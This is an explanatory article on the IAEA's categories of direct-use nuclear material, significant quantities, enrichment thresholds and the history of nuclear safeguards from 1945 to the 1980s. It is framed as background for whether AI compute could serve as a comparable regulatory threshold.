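# Direct-use nuclear material, significant quantities and the search for an AI counterpart

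## Fissile material and the nuclear fuel cycle

Direct-use material is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) term for nuclear material that a state could make into a nuclear explosive without first enriching it or changing it in a reactor. Highly enriched uranium and plutonium are the main examples. The IAEA, founded in 1957, keeps accounts, sends inspectors and runs cameras to check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. These checks are called safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, member countries without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes.

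Inspectors can't watch every gram equally closely, so they plan their work around a "significant quantity" (SQ), which is roughly the amount of material at which nobody can rule out a bomb. One SQ is 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. Some people who want international rules for advanced AI have asked whether AI has a similar physical quantity that an outsider could measure and that separates the dangerous from the ordinary. Computing power is the usual candidate. Whether the comparison holds depends on why the nuclear threshold works, which is largely a matter of physics.

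### Fission and the chain reaction

The number of protons in an atom's nucleus determines which element it is. Every uranium nucleus has 92 protons and every plutonium nucleus has 94. The number of neutrons can vary, and each variant is called an isotope, labeled by its total number of protons and neutrons. Uranium-235 has 143 neutrons and uranium-238 has 146. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, but they respond very differently when a neutron hits them.

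When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two lighter nuclei, called fission products, and releases two or three neutrons. The split releases about a hundred million times more energy per atom than a typical chemical reaction, according to the *Global Fissile Material Report 2022* by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of arms control and non-proliferation experts. Each new neutron can split another nucleus, whose neutrons can split others in turn, creating a chain reaction.

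Whether the chain grows or dies out depends on k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, it runs steadily, as in a power station. If k is above 1, it grows exponentially, and IPFM gives a figure of 80 doublings in a millionth of a second. Since 2⁸⁰ is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ and a kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms, 80 doublings take the reaction from a single nucleus to on the order of a kilogram. Fission of one kilogram releases as much energy as 18,000 tonnes of TNT.

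Neutrons drop out of the chain in two ways. Some escape through the surface of the material, and others end up in a nucleus that swallows them without splitting. Put as an equation:

k = ν × (1 − L) × p

Here ν is the average number of neutrons per fission, L is the fraction that escape, and p is the chance that a neutron which stays inside will cause a fission. If ν is about 2.5, at least 40% of neutrons must cause a new fission to keep the chain going. L is smaller for a bigger lump of material, because it has less surface area relative to its volume (doubling a sphere's radius halves the ratio).

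The critical mass is the amount of material at which k just reaches 1. It depends on the mix of isotopes, the chemical form and whatever surrounds the material, so an element has no single critical mass. It differs from the SQ, which includes an allowance for losses in processing.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) uses "fissile" for isotopes that neutrons of any energy, including slow ones, can split. These isotopes are uranium-233, uranium-235, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241. Uranium-238 and plutonium-240 are "fissionable" but not fissile. The distinction matters a great deal to reactor engineers, but it is a poor guide to what could go into a weapon, because the neutrons in an explosive chain reaction are fast. Plutonium-240, for example, has a critical mass about four times that of plutonium-239, according to IPFM's figures.

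"Fertile" isotopes can be turned into fissile ones. Two occur in nature, uranium-238 and thorium-232. When a uranium-238 nucleus captures a neutron, it becomes plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays, each of which turns a neutron into a proton. Thorium-232 becomes uranium-233 in the same way. Such a change is called transmutation, and in practice it takes a reactor. Of the four fissile isotopes, only uranium-235 exists in the ground in useful amounts.

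### Why the critical mass rises as enrichment falls

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment means raising the uranium-235 share.

Uranium-238 lowers p because a fast neutron that meets a uranium-238 nucleus is more likely to lose energy or be absorbed than to split it. As the share of uranium-235 falls, p falls, and the lump has to be larger to compensate by reducing L. An infinitely large mass would lose no neutrons through its surface, so k would equal ν × p. If that product is below 1, uranium cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction at any mass. According to IPFM, this is the case below about 6% uranium-235.

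The critical mass of uranium is small enough for a person to carry at 90% enrichment and infinite at 6%. Dilution alone would explain only a fifteenfold increase, because a kilogram at 90% contains fifteen times as much uranium-235 as a kilogram at 6%. The rest of the increase occurs because uranium-238 slows or absorbs neutrons.

As enrichment falls, the mass required eventually becomes too large for a usable weapon, but there is no exact physical cutoff. Weapons experts advised the IAEA that a fission weapon of practical size needs uranium enriched above 20%, so the agency defines highly enriched uranium (HEU) as uranium with 20% or more uranium-235, a definition it still used in a report on Iran (IAEA, 2025). Uranium enriched to less than 20% is low enriched uranium (LEU). *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* (Friess, Kütt and colleagues) puts the theoretical limit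 for a practical weapon lower, at just over 10%. The 20% threshold is now disputed because this lower limit falls within the 5% to 20% range of high-assay low enriched uranium (HALEU), which some new reactor designs require.

| Uranium-235 share | Usual name | Uranium needed to hold 1 kg of uranium-235 | Explosive chain reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | about 140 kg | Impossible at any mass |
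| 5% | LEU, top of the usual range for power reactors | 20 kg | Impossible at any mass |
| 6% | HALEU | about 17 kg | Only in an infinite mass (IPFM) |
| 10% | HALEU | 10 kg | Above this, a practical weapon is possible in theory (Friess and colleagues) |
| 20% | HEU begins | 5 kg | Lower limit of direct-use uranium (IAEA) |
| 90% | Weapon-grade HEU | 1.1 kg | Small critical mass; typical of actual weapons (IPFM) |

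Most power reactors run on fuel containing 5% uranium-235 or less, even though uranium below 6% can't sustain an explosive chain reaction. They do this by slowing the neutrons down, usually with water and sometimes with graphite. Uranium-235 is far more likely to split when a slow neutron hits it, and the difference is large enough that a well-arranged reactor can run even on natural uranium. Slow neutrons also take much longer to get from one fission to the next, which is one reason a power reactor can't explode like a nuclear bomb.

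### From the mine to used fuel

The nuclear fuel cycle is the series of steps that uranium goes through on its way into a reactor and out again. Mills near the mine crush uranium ore and extract a uranium oxide concentrate called yellowcake, in which the uranium still has its natural 0.7% of uranium-235. A conversion plant then turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when warmed. None of these steps changes the proportion of uranium-235, and a country cannot make a bomb directly from yellowcake, however much it has.

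Most of the gas then goes to an enrichment plant. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically near-identical and differ in weight by only about 1%, so the plant has to exploit that tiny difference over and over. Nearly all modern plants do it by spinning the gas in centrifuges. What comes out is a product stream with more uranium-235 than the feed and a waste stream, the tails, with less. The uranium-235 has to balance, which fixes how much feed the plant needs:

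feed ÷ product = (product share − tails share) ÷ (feed share − tails share)

Making 1 kg of reactor fuel enriched to 5% uranium-235 takes 9.6 kg of natural uranium, if the natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235 and the tails contain 0.2%. The calculation is (5 − 0.2) ÷ (0.7 − 0.2) = 9.6. The other 8.6 kg leave as depleted uranium.

Uranium can become weapon-usable through enrichment, which chemical processing cannot replace. Uranium enriched to below 20% counts as LEU. At 20% or above, it is HEU and can be used in a weapon without further change in the fuel cycle. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), calls enrichment the main barrier to producing weapon-usable uranium because it is difficult and expensive.

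In the ordinary civilian case, the operator stops enriching at LEU, and a fabrication plant makes it into solid fuel. In the reactor, uranium-235 splits and gives off heat, while some of the uranium-238, which makes up most of the fuel, captures neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. Some of that plutonium also splits, and some captures more neutrons and becomes plutonium-240, 241 or 242. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of these heavier isotopes it contains. Plutonium from a typical power reactor is 50–60% plutonium-239 and about 25% plutonium-240, whereas weapon-grade plutonium is more than 90% plutonium-239. The importance of this difference to a bomb-maker was long disputed.

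Operators remove the fuel after some years. By then it contains leftover uranium, plutonium and intensely radioactive fission products. The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA releases interactive tool on global spent nuclear fuel* puts the total spent fuel discharged from the world's reactors at 447,758 tonnes, measured by heavy metal content. About 322,000 tonnes are stored in pools or dry casks. Operators have reprocessed about 126,000 tonnes, a little over a quarter of the total.

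Reprocessing is the other stage where weapon-usable material appears. A reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel and separates the plutonium and uranium from the fission products. The Union of Concerned Scientists judges this easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements and can be separated chemically. The difficulty is the radiation, which forces operators to work behind thick shielding with remote-handling equipment. Reactors make uranium-233 from thorium, and a chemical plant must then extract it.

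The two routes don't depend on each other. A country can produce plutonium without an enrichment plant if it has a reactor that runs on natural uranium, and it can produce HEU in an enrichment plant without having a reactor. Weapon-usable material also appears elsewhere in the cycle, for instance as HEU fuel for research reactors and naval vessels, but only after enrichment or chemical separation. A state would still have to put any other material in the cycle through one of those two steps before using it in a weapon, and both require a specialised plant.

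### How the IAEA sorts nuclear material

The IAEA defines direct-use material as nuclear material that can be used to make nuclear explosive devices "without transmutation or further enrichment". It includes HEU, uranium-233, and plutonium containing less than 80% plutonium-238. The other nuclear materials, which are natural uranium, depleted uranium, LEU and thorium, are classed as indirect-use. A state would have to enrich them or put them through a reactor before using them in a weapon.

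The agency then divides direct-use material into irradiated material, which contains a substantial amount of fission products from a reactor, and unirradiated material, which does not. This makes three categories in all, ranked by how much work it would take to turn the material into bomb components.

These categories overlap with an older pair of legal terms, which causes some confusion. The IAEA's founding Statute distinguishes "source material", such as natural uranium and thorium, from "special fissionable material", which includes plutonium-239, uranium-233 and any enriched uranium. Reactor fuel enriched to 4% is therefore special fissionable material in law, but indirect-use material when the IAEA plans inspections. The glossary that defines the categories of use has no legal status, so it makes sense to judge them as working tools.

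Nuclear material is direct-use if its isotopes are already suitable for a nuclear explosive, however much chemical processing it still needs. This explains most of the cases that surprise people.

No one could make a weapon from a used fuel assembly as it stands, but the plutonium inside counts as direct-use material because it can be separated chemically, without transmutation or enrichment. A fuel assembly can therefore enter a reactor as indirect-use material and come out containing direct-use material. This slightly complicates the claim that weapon-usable material appears at only two points. The IAEA classifies plutonium as direct-use material from the moment it forms in the reactor. In practice, the plutonium can't be used in a weapon until someone reprocesses the fuel, which moves it from the irradiated category to the unirradiated one.

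Mixed-oxide fuel (MOX) is a commercial blend of uranium oxide and plutonium oxide that some reactors burn in place of LEU. The IAEA classes it as direct-use material, although people tend to assume that blending the plutonium with so much ordinary uranium makes it safe. The Union of Concerned Scientists explains that a straightforward chemical process can separate out the plutonium, and that fresh MOX has none of the fission products that make used fuel so hard to handle. It concludes that MOX is as great a proliferation concern as plutonium itself.

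Blending does work for HEU. Mixing 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium with about 20 kg of natural uranium gives roughly 21 kg at 5%, which is LEU. Recovering the HEU would require an enrichment plant, because uranium-235 and uranium-238 are isotopes of the same element. The plutonium and uranium in MOX are different elements, so a chemist can separate them.

Plutonium containing 80% or more plutonium-238 falls outside the direct-use category because of the heat it produces, even though it could sustain a chain reaction. IPFM lists the same bare critical mass for plutonium-238 as for plutonium-239. But plutonium-238 gives off 560 watts per kilogram as it decays, against 1.9 for plutonium-239, which is why space agencies use it to power probes far from the sun. At the 80% threshold, 8 kg of plutonium would continuously put out about 3.6 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric heaters.

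This exception covers little plutonium. Reactor-grade plutonium produces about 20 watts of heat per kilogram. Even if plutonium-238 produced all of that heat, it could make up no more than 3.6% of the plutonium. That is far below 80%, so all the plutonium that power reactors make in normal operation is direct-use material. The exception does leave a small gap in the definitions. Indirect-use material is "all nuclear material except direct use material", which, read literally, includes high-purity plutonium-238, but the IAEA sets no SQ for it.

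Reactors also produce neptunium and americium. The Statute doesn't name either as nuclear material, so neither counts as direct-use or indirect-use, even though isotopes of both can sustain a chain reaction. The IAEA tracks separated neptunium and americium through a side arrangement with the countries concerned.

### What the radiation of used fuel changes

Fission products give off so much radiation that people can handle used fuel only by remote control, so IPFM considers its theft or diversion "a rather unrealistic scenario". Separated plutonium is extremely dangerous to inhale, but a worker can handle it without radiation shielding, and a small container of it is easy to move.

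Someone who wanted the plutonium in used fuel would first have to move heavy, lethally radioactive fuel in shielded casks, then process it in a shielded chemical plant. The IAEA therefore allows one to three months in its planning for turning material in used fuel into weapon components, against one to three weeks for separated oxides or fresh MOX. The radiation slows the process without changing what the material is, and a state that already has a reprocessing plant has done most of the preparation.

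The protection also weakens with age because fission products decay, so fuel that has sat in a cask for many decades is less dangerous to handle than fuel fresh from the reactor. The IAEA's definition refers only to "substantial amounts" of fission products, without giving a number, so it doesn't fix the point at which very old fuel would stop counting as irradiated.

Material without this protection is a small fraction of what the fuel cycle handles. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) puts the world total at the start of 2025 at about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, compared with hundreds of thousands of tonnes of used fuel. Most of the HEU, about 1,100 tonnes, is in weapons or available for them. Most of the plutonium, about 430 tonnes, is not available for weapons, and much of that came from civilian reprocessing in Britain,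 France and Russia. Countries without nuclear weapons hold only about 4 tonnes of the HEU and own about 47 tonnes of the plutonium, nearly all of which belongs to Japan. International safeguards cover less than 1% of the world's HEU, and safeguards or other monitoring cover a little under a third of its separated plutonium.

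## 1945–1968: the first attempts to separate dangerous from safe nuclear activities

Governments began trying to separate safe from dangerous uses of atomic energy within months of the first bombs, when there was hardly any civilian nuclear industry to regulate. On 15 November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada warned against spreading practical nuclear knowledge before there were safeguards that all nations could accept. *IAEA Safeguards* (IAEA, 1983) dates this use of the word "safeguards" to the same year.

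### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what such safeguards might look like. The committee relied on a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, was a member of the board. The State Department published their work that March as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

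*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that control was feasible because nobody could make nuclear explosives or power on a large scale without uranium. It said the problem would have been vastly harder if clay or iron had worked just as well. It anticipated a constant stream of new knowledge, but did not expect this to change the problem so fast that safeguards became impossible.

The consultants considered leaving nuclear plants in national hands under international inspection, but rejected this because they thought it would breed irritation, suspicion and deceit. They thought a single international agency that owned everything would have fewer of these problems, but it would still be hard to live under, and governments might refuse it. They therefore proposed that an international authority would own and run the dangerous activities, and that nations and companies could carry on the rest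 fairly freely.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* classed an activity as safe only if it was "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons", even with very little supervision and whatever the operators intended. An activity was dangerous if it solved any one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning that into a weapon. Mining was therefore dangerous, even though ore is useless for a bomb without extensive further facilities. A reactor or separation plant was also dangerous if a fairly minor change in how it ran would let it make bomb material.

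The dangerous list came to four items:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
- enrichment by any known method
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it
- research on atomic explosives

The consultants classed small research reactors and radioactive tracers for medicine and science as safe. With less confidence, they also classed as safe large power reactors running on specially diluted fuel, which they called "denatured".

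They also counted material as not dangerous if the quantity was small compared with what a weapon needs, though they gave no figure. Their proposed criterion combined the two tests and applied only to installations that did not themselves make large quantities of bomb material.

| | Too little for a bomb | Large amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Denatured material | Safe | Possibly safe, with some supervision |
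| Material not denatured | Possibly safe, with some supervision | Dangerous |

The IAEA still asks both questions, since its significant quantity is an amount of a particular kind of material, but it dropped the consultants' remedy of international ownership.

### Denaturing, and why it failed for plutonium

Denaturing a fissile material means diluting it with another isotope of the same element so that it is unusable in a bomb but still works in a reactor. The term comes from industrial alcohol, which manufacturers make undrinkable. As with blended-down HEU, chemistry can't separate the isotopes. Uranium-238 denatures uranium-235, and plutonium-240 was the obvious candidate for denaturing plutonium.

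Much of the plan's appeal rested on denatured fuel, which would let nations own power reactors of up to a million kilowatts. The reactors could not contain extra uranium or thorium from which to breed more fissile material. The consultants estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs. But the fuel had to come from dangerous plants, which would generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from a safe reactor, so at best nations could control only about half of all nuclear power.

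The public overestimated how much protection denaturing gave. General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, convened twelve of its leading scientists, including Oppenheimer, to clarify the matter. In a statement that the State Department (1946) released on 9 April, they said that denaturing could not provide adequate safety by itself. They wrote that denatured material would in some cases still make a weapon, though a far less effective one. Removing the diluent would require a smaller plant of the same general type as the wartime enrichment works at Oak Ridge. Building one and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years. A country that already had such a plant would need only months, so it would be unwise to count on even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plant existed.

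Secrecy kept the scientists from explaining that plutonium was the material that could not be made unusable in a bomb by mixing in another isotope. Uranium containing enough uranium-238 cannot explode at any mass, but plutonium-240 can itself sustain a fast chain reaction. Adding plutonium-240 makes the weapon worse and increases the amount of plutonium needed, but the critical mass remains finite at any proportion.

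In 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear device at its Nevada site that used reactor-grade plutonium instead of weapon-grade. According to the US Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, the test succeeded, with a yield below 20 kilotons, and the government kept this secret until July 1977. The test showed that reactor-grade plutonium can be used in a nuclear explosive, though not that it makes a convenient or dependable weapon. That is enough to bring it under a rule meant to cover any material whose use in a bomb can't be ruled out.

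Denaturing worked so well for uranium that people stopped noticing it. Low enriched uranium, which fuels most of the world's power reactors, is in effect denatured uranium-235. The closest remaining equivalent for plutonium is the IAEA's exception for material rich in plutonium-238, which covers almost none of the plutonium that power reactors make. The 1946 consultants had warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", and that a control agency would deserve confidence only if it was qualified to keep re-examining that line.

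### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as US representative for this purpose, presented the scheme to the United Nations. The Baruch Plan followed the Acheson-Lilienthal recommendations, according to Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021). An International Atomic Development Authority would own and control uranium mines and the plants that produced fissile material, and it would inspect and license other nuclear facilities.

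The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. Berkhout (1997), in *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, gives two reasons. The United States intended to keep its bombs until the control system was in place, while Moscow wanted all nuclear weapons destroyed first. Moscow also saw the inspections as a threat to its sovereignty. Baruch had made agreement harder by insisting that no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator from punishment. None of these disputes was about which activities were dangerous, so the plan's collapse is weak evidence against its technical division between dangerous and safe activities. By 1949 the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, and the United States no longer had a monopoly to bargain with.

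A much narrower version of the plan would have put essentially only enrichment and reprocessing plants under international ownership and management, leaving every other nuclear activity in national hands under international safeguards. That would have included mines and plutonium-producing reactors, both on the 1946 list, presumably because a bomb-maker can't use ore or used fuel without one of those two kinds of plant. The IAEA mentions this version in one sentence, without a date or an author, so it's hard to know how seriously anyone negotiated over it. Proposals in the 1970s for shared fuel-cycle centres revived the idea.

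### Atoms for Peace and "special fissionable material"

Once international ownership was no longer an option, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain turned to secrecy, and until 1955 they treated the transfer of nuclear technology, materials or information as a crime. This did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons. By the early 1950s all three had made bombs, and France looked likely to follow.

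President Eisenhower proposed a new international agency in his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN in December 1953. States would give it uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles, and it would distribute the material under safeguards to countries that wanted it for peaceful purposes. A 1954 US law made nuclear exports under safeguards possible. At a UN conference in 1955, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France declassified nuclear technology generally, except for methods of enriching uranium.

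So for a time the four governments treated only enrichment as dangerous. The 1946 consultants had put plutonium extraction on the same list as enrichment, but it was now open science. The effects were still visible in 1983, when the IAEA estimated that probably 20 to 25 countries were technically able to reprocess used fuel, while ten or more had acquired enrichment technology.

The new agency, the IAEA, never became the bank that Eisenhower had described. Its Statute gave it limited rights to take custody of nuclear material, but Berkhout notes that it has never used them. Instead, it inspected plants that nations owned. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had rejected this arrangement, writing that the chances of safeguarding the future were "hopeless" if nations carried on intrinsically dangerous activities themselves.

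Article XX of the Statute also gives the most important material a legal name, "special fissionable material", which covers plutonium-239, uranium-233, enriched uranium and anything containing them.

The definition reliably separates material that comes out of the ground from material that has been through an enrichment plant or a reactor, but it doesn't separate materials by how useful they are in a bomb. Uranium counts as enriched as soon as its share of uranium-235 is above the natural level, so fuel at 1% and weapon-grade metal at 93% have the same legal status. Plutonium has the same status whether it is inside intensely radioactive used fuel or stored in a can as pure oxide. The definition also sets no minimum amount. It was good enough for deciding which materials safeguards could cover, but inspectors also had to decide how often to visit.

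### The effective kilogram

The first answer came in the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), the rulebook for its earliest inspections, which covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts. An appendix converted partly enriched uranium into an equivalent amount of fully enriched uranium by multiplying its mass by the square of its enrichment, so 5 kg of uranium at 20% enrichment counted as 200 grams, the level below which safeguards did not apply. The rulebook also exempted mines, mining equipment and ore-processing plants, although the consultants had put mining first on their list of dangerous activities fifteen years earlier.

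By 1968 the converted unit had a name, the "effective kilogram". The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968) counts a kilogram of plutonium as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the rule is:

effective kilograms = weight of uranium in kilograms × (enrichment)²

Enrichment here is a fraction, so 4% is 0.04. Weight times enrichment gives the weight of uranium-235, and the formula multiplies this by the enrichment again, so each kilogram of uranium-235 counts for more the more highly enriched the uranium is. Below 1% enrichment, the document instead sets fixed factors of 0.0001 for natural uranium and 0.00005 for the most depleted uranium. The factor for thorium is also 0.00005.

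In reactor fuel enriched to 4%, 25 kg of uranium-235 is spread through 625 kg of uranium, which counts as 625 × 0.04² = 1 effective kilogram. The values for the same amount of uranium-235 at higher and lower enrichments are as follows.

| Enrichment | Uranium holding 25 kg of uranium-235 | Effective kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | about 3,570 kg | 0.36 |
| 4% | 625 kg | 1 |
| 20% | 125 kg | 5 |
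| 90% | 27.8 kg | 22.5 |

The number of effective kilograms set the maximum number of routine inspections. For a reactor, the IAEA used the largest of three figures: the material on site, the amount passing through each year, and the special fissionable material the reactor could produce in a year. A figure of up to 1 effective kilogram meant no routine inspections, more than 5 and up to 10 meant at most two a year, and more than 60 meant inspectors could come at any time. Inspectors could visit a reprocessing plant at any time if its annual throughput exceeded 5 effective kilograms. When setting the actual number of visits to a reactor, the IAEA also had to consider whether the country had a reprocessing plant. The 1968 document had special procedures for reprocessing, conversion and fuel fabrication plants but none for enrichment plants.

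The unit's obvious attraction was that it had no sharp threshold. Uranium at 19% counted for slightly less than uranium at 21%, which seems about right physically. Its weakness was that material that can't explode could add up to a large total. A stock of 100 tonnes of 4% fuel comes to 160 effective kilograms, which is more than the total for 100 kg of plutonium. That was tolerable for scheduling inspections, because such fuel would give a country with an enrichment plant a long head start. But an inspector couldn't tell from a total in effective kilograms whether a bomb was possible.

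The same document already contained the 20% line, in a rule that let a country exempt up to 1 kg of special fissionable material from safeguards. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counted towards the kilogram by its weight of uranium-235. Below 20%, the IAEA multiplied the uranium's weight by five times the square of its enrichment, which gives the same result at exactly 20% but falls faster as enrichment decreases. The 1960s rules had both a smooth scale and a change of formula at 20%, for different purposes.

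### The UN report of 1967

The amounts that the IAEA later adopted came from a UN study of the effects and cost of nuclear weapons. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General, U Thant, for the study in December 1966, and he appointed twelve experts to write it. They included Vasily Emelyanov from the Soviet Union, Solly Zuckerman from Britain and Vikram Sarabhai, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission. They signed a unanimous text on 6 October 1967, and the United Nations published it as *Effects of the Possible Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1968).

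The two figures are in the chapter on economics because the experts needed them to price a warhead. They wrote that a warhead of about 20 kilotons, roughly the yield they gave for the bombs dropped on Japan, would take about 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90–95%, or about 8 kg of plutonium that was 95% plutonium-239. At $11,000 to $12,000 a kilogram, the uranium would cost around $300,000. The smallest plutonium complex they costed would produce 8 kg a year, enough for one warhead, at about $900,000 a kilogram.

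Uranium's lower price assumed enormous enrichment plants, and the three American ones had cost about $2.3 billion to build. The experts therefore reasoned that a country wanting only a few warheads a year would probably choose plutonium, particularly if it already had a civilian nuclear programme. They expected the growth of nuclear power to yield enough plutonium by 1980 for thousands of bombs each year, and they did not reduce that estimate to account for the isotopes once supposed to denature plutonium.

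They argued more broadly that warheads were the cheap part of a nuclear force. A modest force of a hundred warheads with bombers and missiles would cost at least $1.7 billion over ten years. Only about seven countries beyond the five nuclear powers could pay for that without diverting a major part of their technical resources from constructive work.

The IAEA cites this study as the source of its "threshold amounts", on which it based the significant quantities. The figures are in some ways an odd basis for an inspection system. The experts gave round numbers without a derivation, and remarked that military secrecy severely limited what had been published about assembling warheads. They estimated what a typical first-generation bomb would use, whereas inspectors need to know the smallest amount that ought to worry them. Both figures were also for weapon-grade material, while most of what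 inspectors deal with is not weapon-grade. But twelve experts from both sides of the Cold War had agreed on them, which was true of no other public figure at the time.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, less than nine months after the experts finished, and came into force in March 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to open their whole civilian nuclear industry to the IAEA, which until then had mostly inspected particular plants or shipments.

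The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty does not list dangerous activities. A member may enrich uranium or separate plutonium as long as the IAEA can inspect, and Article IV commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of nuclear equipment and information for peaceful uses. A member may also leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it would still have any plants it had built.

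The IAEA describes nuclear material, rather than the facility that holds it, as the principal object of safeguards under the treaty. Inspectors had to determine whether any material had gone missing anywhere in the nuclear industries of countries like West Germany and Japan. Measurements at large plants are never exact, so some discrepancy would always turn up. The treaty does not specify how large a discrepancy should count as an alarm.

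## 1970–1983: how the significant quantities and detection times were set

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required every member without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and in 1970 a committee of the agency's member states began drafting a model text. The governments disagreed widely at first, as the IAEA reported in its *Bulletin* at the time. The IAEA still bases its agreements under the treaty on the text they agreed on, which is known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

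Under paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, the technical objective of safeguards is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful use, and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. Diversion here includes taking material "for purposes unknown", so inspectors don't have to show that missing plutonium went into a bomb, only that nobody can account for it.

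But the paragraph does not define "timely" or "significant quantities", or say how great the risk of detection has to be. An inspectorate can't plan a year's work on that basis. The IAEA concluded that it needed four numbers:

- the significant quantity, meaning how much missing material inspectors should be able to detect
- the detection time, meaning how long a diversion may go unnoticed
- the detection probability, meaning how likely inspectors are to notice it
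- the false-alarm probability, meaning how often the statistics may point to missing material when nothing is missing

### Who chose the numbers

In 1975 the IAEA's Director General set up the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI) with ten experts from member states. *SAGSI*, by John Carlson, who chaired the group from 2001 to 2006, lists the interpretation of paragraph 28 among the group's first tasks. Members serve as individuals, but their governments nominate them and must consent to their appointment, and most come from their country's safeguards authority. Carlson values the group partly as a way to gauge what governments will accept. Its reports are confidential, so little of its reasoning is public.

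Carlson credits SAGSI with a leading part in developing the significant quantity, but *The Present Status of IAEA Safeguards on Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, published by the IAEA in 1980, gives it a smaller one. It explains that SAGSI "confirmed on a preliminary basis" the quantities that the agency's staff were already using. SAGSI did more on timing, making the estimates itself and recommending how to use them. The staff were working on the same problem, and Shea, Tolchenkov and Hough (1978), in *Studies of Technical Criteria for the Application of IAEA Safeguards*, described a system of criteria, still under development, that would clarify the objective in paragraph 28.

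The IAEA's governing board received the resulting goals in the agency's safeguards report for 1977. The goals were provisional, and in 1983 the IAEA still expected to replace them when it had something better, but the quantities have not changed since.

### From one warhead to a whole category

The IAEA's threshold amounts were the approximate quantities of material needed for one explosive device. For plutonium and weapon-grade uranium, they were the same as the UN experts' figures, 8 kg and 25 kg. The threshold for uranium-233 was 8 kg.

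These amounts allow for manufacturing losses, but the definition doesn't specify how much of the 8 kg is for losses. The IAEA acknowledged in 1983 that countries with nuclear weapons could use less material with highly sophisticated techniques, but it treated those as special cases it didn't need to consider. Critics have since disputed that judgment.

To plan inspections, the IAEA needed a figure for every kind of nuclear material. For direct-use material, it kept the existing weights but applied them more broadly. The 8 kg figure now covered any plutonium with less than 80% plutonium-238, and the 25 kg figure covered the uranium-235 in any uranium enriched to 20% or more.

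| Material | One significant quantity | What the IAEA weighs |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg | All the plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | The uranium-233 |
| HEU (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg | The uranium-235 |
| LEU, natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | The uranium-235, or all the uranium for the tonnage figures |
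| Thorium | 20 tonnes | All the thorium |

The uranium figure changed slightly when it became a significant quantity. The UN experts wrote of 25 kg of uranium, which at 93% enrichment contains about 23 kg of uranium-235. The significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, which would take nearly 27 kg of the same uranium. The difference of about 7% hardly matters given the rounding in the original figures.

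Widening the description to include material below weapon grade had a larger effect. Uranium-238 hampers the chain reaction, so a bomb-maker would need more uranium-235 at 20% enrichment than at 90%, but the IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235 for both. It also uses the same 8 kg for plutonium from power reactors, which contains more of the isotopes with a higher critical mass than weapon-grade plutonium does. So if 8 kg and 25 kg are right for weapon-grade material, they are cautious for everything else in the category.

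The 75 kg for indirect-use uranium is harder to trace. The IAEA's 1983 booklet compares it with the uranium-235 in about 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Natural uranium is 0.71% uranium-235. Ten tonnes therefore contain 71 kg, and it would take 10.6 tonnes to reach 75 kg, so the IAEA evidently rounded.

The equivalent for depleted uranium fits less well, because 20 tonnes would contain 75 kg of uranium-235 only if the uranium were 0.375% uranium-235. Enrichment plant tails often contain less than that, and at 0.2% the 20 tonnes contain 40 kg. Measured by uranium-235 content, the IAEA's threshold is therefore stricter for depleted uranium than for natural uranium, though depleted uranium is less useful.

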